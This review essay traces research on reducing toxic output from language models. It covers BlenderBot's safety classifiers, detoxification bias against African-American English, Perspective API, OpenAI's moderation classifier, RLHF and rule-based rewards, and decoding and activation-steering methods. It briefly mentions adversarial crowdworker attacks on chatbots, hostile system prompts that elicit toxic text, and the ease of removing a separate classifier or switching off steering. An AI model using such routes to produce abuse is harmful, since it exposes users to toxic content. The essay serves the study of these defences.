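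Jing Xu's team designed the last system in the post on the assumption that any single method will sometimes fail. They started with BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion weights, and added a classifier that checks both the user's messages and the bot's replies. If the classifier flags either one, the system changes the subject. When a user in one test conversation called old people gross, the bot without the classifier agreed, while the protected version suggested talking about Gary Numan.

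To train a stronger classifier, the team paid crowdworkers to goad chatbots into offensive replies and collected 5,784 such conversations. They also trained a classifier to spot topics to avoid, including politics, religion, drugs and medical advice. Human raters then judged each system's replies in 180 adversarial conversations that the team had kept out of training:

| System | Acceptable replies |
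|---|---|
| BlenderBot alone | 55.0% |
| With safe replies added to its training | 75.6% |
| With a safety classifier | 87.2% |
| With a classifier trained on adversarial conversations | 94.4% |
| With that classifier and topic avoidance | 96.6% |

The second row is an attempt to make the model itself safe. The researchers kept the offensive messages in its training data but replaced the replies with a change of subject, because a model trained without offensive conversations may just copy the abuse it receives. This method suits a model that others will download, since they could remove a separate classifier, but it worked less well than the classifier.

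Weng warns that too many false alarms would ruin the conversation. In ordinary chats, the system with the adversarially trained classifier changed the subject in only 0.3% of its replies, and people found it about as engaging as plain BlenderBot. Adding topic avoidance raised the rate to 4.8% and produced only four more safe replies among the 180 tested. The safety figures are strong, but the test conversations came from the same collection as the classifier's training data, and workers had written them to attack earlier bots. A determined user attacking the finished system could probably get more unsafe replies from it.

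### Two tests from 2021

Albert Xu, Pathak and colleagues published *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* in April 2021, a few weeks after Weng's post. They applied four methods to GPT-2 and measured perplexity on harmless tweets. The methods were further training on non-toxic text, PPLM, GeDi (which steers with a small labelled model), and picking the least toxic of ten outputs. PPLM made perplexity 2.1 times as high on tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 times as high on tweets that mentioned minorities.

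They also had pairs of tweets with the same content in the two dialects. Plain GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African-American English versions. With GeDi at a strong setting, it was almost 400 times as high. That figure overstates the practical harm, because a few words with near-zero probability can raise perplexity enormously even if the model's text is still readable.

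The team's human ratings are better evidence on that point. Crowdworkers read the first halves of 100 tweets, 50 in each dialect, and compared the detoxified models' continuations with plain GPT-2's. Every method reduced toxicity, but the quality of the text was consistently worse after prompts in African-American English. Raters preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic only half as often after those prompts as after the others.

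Albert Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. Crowdworkers unfamiliar with African-American English often mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse mentions minorities. A model that learns to avoid text labelled toxic therefore also learns to avoid the dialect and mentions of these groups. Weng had already warned that labellers' backgrounds matter and that Perspective overestimates the toxicity of such text. But she presented this as a flaw in detection and did not say that detoxification would pass it on to the language model.

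In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind asked whether lower Perspective scores meant less toxic text. They trained a model with 1.4 billion weights and applied three methods: removing toxic documents from the training data, filtering the output, and PPLM. On non-toxic prompts, the strictest training filter, which kept only 22% of the documents, lowered the toxicity probability from 44% to 17%. Filtering the standard model's output instead lowered it to 5%, and combining all three methods lowered it to 1%.

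They then gave human raters 300 samples from each version, with at least three raters per sample, and included extra samples with high Perspective scores. The average human rating fell roughly in line with the automatic one, so the methods worked. However, after strong detoxification, raters often disagreed with the high scores that remained. Suppose, for example, that Perspective flags 100 abusive texts and 20 harmless ones, and a method removes 95 of the abusive texts and 10 of the harmless ones. Then 10 of the 15 texts still flagged are false alarms, and lowering the score further mostly removes harmless writing.

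Welbl and colleagues also found that detoxification made the model worse at predicting text, especially text by and about marginalised groups. This confirmed Albert Xu's result on a different model. Weng had objected to relying on Perspective alone when she discussed self-debiasing, but not when she reported Gehman's figures, which depend on it just as much. The DeepMind team also filtered its training data with Perspective, so its automatic score partly measured Perspective's consistency with itself.

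Jigsaw also retrained the service without announcing every change. When other researchers rescored Gehman's prompts with a later version, the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, according to Hartmann and colleagues. Scores from different years are therefore comparable only if someone rescores the same texts. Perspective API is still operating in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as the service's last day. Hartmann's team has archived scores for 5.9 million texts, but from January nobody will be able to use the service to rescore old texts or score a new model's output.

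## Who used the posts, and what became of the methods?

The documented readers of the January post mostly used it as an overview of the field. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) divide earlier work on control into "trainable decoding", "smart-prompt design" and fine-tuning. They cite Weng only under fine-tuning, next to the GeDi paper. But the other two labels are headings in her post, which also covers the papers they give as examples of each, so they probably took the whole division from her.

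Guande He based a lecture on the post and credited "Lilian Weng's wonderful blog" on the title slide of He (2022), *Controllable Neural Language Generation*. The 56 slides keep Weng's three families of methods, repeat her guess about fine-tuning an ordinary model with control codes, and add methods from 2021 and 2022. One of these, black-box tuning, adjusts the vectors of a prompt by trial and error, so it does not need the model's gradients, which companies such as OpenAI did not release. Two slides cover learning from human preferences, both on Ziegler's 2019 experiments. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with that method and released it a month after the date on the slides, 28 October 2022.

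Other mentions of the posts are less substantial. Chinese-language notes on the January post appeared within weeks. The researcher Pan Lu recommended it on Twitter in March 2023, according to the recommendation site upcarta, as relevant to making models like ChatGPT hallucinate less and follow people's intentions better. Weng's post on attacks against language models also links to the January post. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) cites the March post as reference 836.

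None of these readers criticises either post. A survey contains few testable claims of its own, and later critics focused on the papers Weng covered.

### From a content filter to written policies

OpenAI's early API came with a content filter that labelled text as safe, sensitive or unsafe. The company had set the filter to be cautious, so it raised many false alarms. In August 2022 OpenAI replaced it with the moderation endpoint, which classifies text into categories of undesired content. Weng says her Applied Research team launched the endpoint.

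She was also one of three lead authors on the paper that explains how it works, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The classifier scores each text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, rather than for "toxicity". It gives separate scores for the worst forms of the first three: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence. These extra scores give some indication of severity, which a Perspective toxicity score does not. For several categories, the team also defined similar but harmless content, such as sex education, or quoting a hateful remark in order to comment on it.

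Labellers worked from detailed instructions, which the team revised in regular meetings about borderline cases. To check the labels, auditors reviewed ten texts in each category that a labeller had marked as undesired and ten that the model rated as probably undesired. They didn't measure overall agreement, because only 0.17% of a random sample of text from OpenAI's customers was hateful, so a labeller who never marked anything as hateful would have been right 99.8% of the time.

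The team needed a way to find rare content without reading everything, and used active learning, in which the current model helps choose what people label next:

1. The model scores a large random batch of customers' text.
2. People label a selection from it. Some texts are random, some have high scores, and some have scores near 0.5, where the model is least certain.
3. The team retrains the model on the larger dataset and starts again.

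Hateful threats made up 0.03% of a random sample and 0.67% of a sample chosen this way. At those rates, people would have to label about 330,000 random texts to find 100 threats, but only about 15,000 texts chosen this way.

Much of this matches the advice in Weng's March post, which also recommended detailed guidelines, checks against expert labels, and having people attack the classifier to find its weaknesses. Markov and colleagues do not cite the post, but they cite eight of its 15 references and quote two of the same definitions of toxicity. Weng wrote the post and co-wrote the paper, so this overlap is not evidence that the post influenced anyone else at OpenAI.

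The paper also goes beyond the post with findings that required data from real customers. Weng's appendix lists public datasets, but classifiers trained on such data did badly on OpenAI's traffic, where texts were longer and often contained several worked examples for the model to imitate. The researchers measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a classifier that finds every undesired text without a false alarm. For self-harm, a model trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.06. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised that to 0.09, and adding 60,000 labelled examples from real traffic raised it to 0.62.

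Markov and colleagues are also more doubtful about majority votes, which Weng had listed as good practice. A majority can outvote the labellers who belong to the group under discussion, and they warn that this may mute the views of marginalised people.

The same measure gives a mixed comparison with Perspective API:

| Test data | Category | Perspective API | OpenAI's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
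| OpenAI's public test set | Hate | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| OpenAI's public test set | Violence | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Jigsaw's comments | Toxic | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Jigsaw's comments | Threat | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Tweets | Hate | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Posts from a white supremacist forum | Hate | 0.88 | 0.91 |

In these rows, each classifier did better on data labelled with its own maker's categories. The last two rows are the fairest test because neither dataset was in OpenAI's training data, and OpenAI's lead in those rows was small. Some categories also match only roughly. For example, OpenAI had no "toxic" category, so the researchers used its harassment score.

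The classifier also had some of the old biases. An early version labelled the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. The team wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled them with groups of people and objects such as "black blanket", to teach the model that neither a group's name nor a negative word is hateful by itself. This helped, but in the published version the word "gay" could still raise a text's hate score. Only about 5% of the training texts were in languages other than English.

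A classifier of this kind has its categories built in. If a company changes its rules, people have to relabel data and retrain the model. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of downloadable models that avoid this. A developer supplies a written policy along with the text to check, and the model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. CoPE, a smaller model that the company Zentropi described the same year, also works from a written policy. Its developers trained it on the same texts under contradictory policies so that it could not just memorise which texts were bad.

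Weng had left the definition of toxicity to whoever wrote the labellers' instructions. With these models, the instructions go straight to the classifier, so changing the definition takes a few minutes of editing. The older approach is still useful because reasoning about every text is slow and expensive. OpenAI also acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate.

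### Training the model to behave

In January 2022, OpenAI presented InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF. Long Ouyang and colleagues had labellers write good answers to customers' requests and rank the model's own answers, then trained GPT-3 on this data using the three-stage method from the summarisation work. People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

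The effect on toxicity was much smaller. On prompts from Gehman's dataset, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when both were told to be respectful. This advantage disappeared without that instruction, and InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3 when both were told to be toxic. RLHF had mainly taught the model to follow instructions, and during training the labellers were told to put helpfulness to the user first.

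*More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) reports a similar result for other models. Toxicity rose slightly when the models learned from example answers and fell again when they learned from preferences, so the net effect was negligible. This may be because most of the preference comparisons were between two harmless answers, and the models could learn nothing about toxicity from these. Perspective flagged only 5.7% of the answers people had chosen and 8.6% of those they had rejected.

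OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did far better on this test than GPT-2. *DecodingTrust* (2023) found that their chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 was around 1% for non-toxic prompts; GPT-2's had been 47%. Perspective had changed between the two measurements, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is too wide for that to explain much of it. OpenAI has not published enough about how it trained these models to show how much of the improvement came from RLHF and how much from other safety work. The models still followed instructions, so a hostile system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) could make them write toxic text.

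*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found that all the models tested were still highly likely to give toxic responses to toxic prompts, though models explicitly fine-tuned against toxicity were less likely to.

Human preferences are also a clumsy way to teach detailed rules, as Tong Mu and colleagues at OpenAI, including Weng, described in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). When labellers ranked answers to people who mentioned self-harm, for example, some favoured answers that gave an American hotline number, which would not help someone in another country. The rankings also became out of date whenever OpenAI changed its policy.

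Mu's team broke the policy into simple statements that are either true or false of an answer, such as "contains a brief apology" or "is judgmental towards the user". A language model estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and the reward during training is

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

Here $R_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness preferences, $\phi_i$ is the estimate for statement $i$, and $w_i$ is its weight. Suppose a refusal has a helpfulness reward of 1.0, the estimate that it is judgmental is 1, and that statement has a weight of −2. The total is −1.0, so a polite refusal with a helpfulness reward of only 0.5 scores higher.

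This is close to the weighted word features of Hafez, the poetry program. In Mu's version, the features describe a whole answer, and a language model judges them in context. Their weighted sum shapes the model's weights during training, so it adds no computation when the model writes. The team measured how well models refused what they should and answered everything else, using a combined score where 100 is perfect. Training with rules scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for training on human safety preferences.

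### Steering while the model writes

Guided decoding had a strong year after Weng's posts. Alisa Liu and colleagues introduced DExperts in May 2021. It uses two small language models, an "expert" fine-tuned on non-toxic text and an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on toxic text, and multiplies the large model's probability for each word by a power of their ratio:

$$\tilde{p}(w) \propto p(w) \left(\frac{p^{+}(w)}{p^{-}(w)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

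where $p^{+}$ is the expert's probability, $p^{-}$ the anti-expert's, and $\alpha$ the strength. Suppose the expert gives a slur a probability of 0.0001 and the anti-expert gives it 0.01. At a strength of 2, the slur's weight falls by a factor of 10,000. Self-debiasing penalises such rare words much less. In Liu's tests on non-toxic prompts, DExperts cut the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 from 52% to 13%, compared with 22% for GeDi.

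The later record of these methods is uneven. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, ran 12 systems on the same prompts and judged the results with the same classifiers, three for each attribute. They did not test toxicity, but they did test whether the systems could write positive or negative text on request:

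| System | Texts with the wanted sentiment | Seconds per text | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 73.8% | 37.4 | 1.5 GB |
| GeDi | 91.2% | 2.8 | 9.4 GB |
| DExperts | 50.4% | 0.2 | 9.2 GB |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, given a plain instruction | 90.7% | 1.9 | 137.9 GB |

DExperts had reported 95.4% on one of these prompt sets, but Lorandi and Belz measured 50.5%. Half the requests were for positive text and half for negative, so a program that ignored the request would also score about 50%. A fault in the rerun is therefore at least as likely as a false claim in the original paper. Lorandi and Belz ran each system's published code as a black box and do not explain the gap. Still, five of the eight scores they could compare with the original papers were lower in their tests, and the old and new scores were only weakly related. PPLM did slightly better than its developers had reported.

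They conclude that specialised systems consistently outperform general-purpose models. This was clearly true of GeDi for topic, where it succeeded 84.0% of the time against 55.6% for Llama 2. For sentiment, Llama 2 came within two points of the best system and needed only a typed instruction. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and models have improved greatly since then. The specialised systems used far less memory, but mostly because they steered versions of GPT-2, whose writing few people would now choose.

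Guided decoding probably lost its importance for ordinary users mainly because models learned to follow plain instructions. In 2021, a customer who wanted a cheerful story had to find a suitable opening or add components around the model. After instruction training, the customer could ask for a cheerful story. This training also changed prompt design, which was mostly automatic in Weng's survey. Her March 2023 introduction to prompt engineering is mainly about wording that a person can write.

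Researchers still work on guided decoding for detoxification. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) treats it as one of three main approaches, along with changing the model's weights and steering its internal states. DExperts is awkward to move between models because the large and small models must share a vocabulary. *UniDetox* (2025) avoids this problem by using GPT-2 to produce a detoxifying text and then fine-tuning other models on it. This reduced toxicity in three models of about 7 billion weights each, with the same settings for all three. A written safety instruction did little or nothing to reduce toxicity in those models, so instructions are not a general substitute for these methods.

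#### Adding a vector to the model's activations

PPLM computed a new change to the hidden states for every token. Subramani and colleagues showed that one fixed change can be enough. They took a small version of GPT-2, left its weights alone, and searched for a list of numbers that would make the model write one particular sentence when added to its hidden states. They called this list a steering vector. It reproduced sentences almost perfectly when added in the middle layers, but almost never worked when added just before the output. The team suggests that DExperts, which acts on the output, might do better by intervening earlier.

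A vector for one sentence has little practical use, since anyone who has the sentence can copy it. The useful step is to subtract the average vector of one kind of text from the average of another:

$$z_{\text{new}} = z_{\text{sentence}} + \lambda\,(\bar{z}_{\text{positive}} - \bar{z}_{\text{negative}})$$

With $\lambda$ at 1.5, this turned "the desserts were very bland" into "the desserts were very tasty". Calculating the difference took only 100 labelled sentences of each kind, and ten were enough for competitive results. Pushing "the taste is excellent!" towards the negative at the same strength produced a string of repetitions about a bitter taste. PPLM had the same problem when its changes were too large.

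Later researchers applied the idea to whole attributes, including toxicity. For *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), researchers tested developers' usual assumption that cleaner data makes a safer model. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with a billion weights, with different shares of text from the forum 4chan. More 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic. But when the researchers steered the models' activations away from toxicity, the version trained with 10% toxic data ended up less toxic than the one trained on clean data. With weak steering, it beat all the other detoxification methods they compared and lost the least ability to predict ordinary text. Prompting the model to avoid toxicity also worked better on this version than on the one trained on clean data.

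The researchers' explanation is that a model that has seen plenty of abuse represents it more distinctly, so steering the model away from abuse disturbs less of everything else. This fits Weng's objection to self-debiasing, that a model cannot correct what it does not detect, and the Facebook team's reason for keeping offensive messages in its chatbot's training data. The experiments used a small model, though, and the benefit depends on steering the model after training. Anyone who downloads such a model and switches the steering off has a more toxic model than one trained on clean text.
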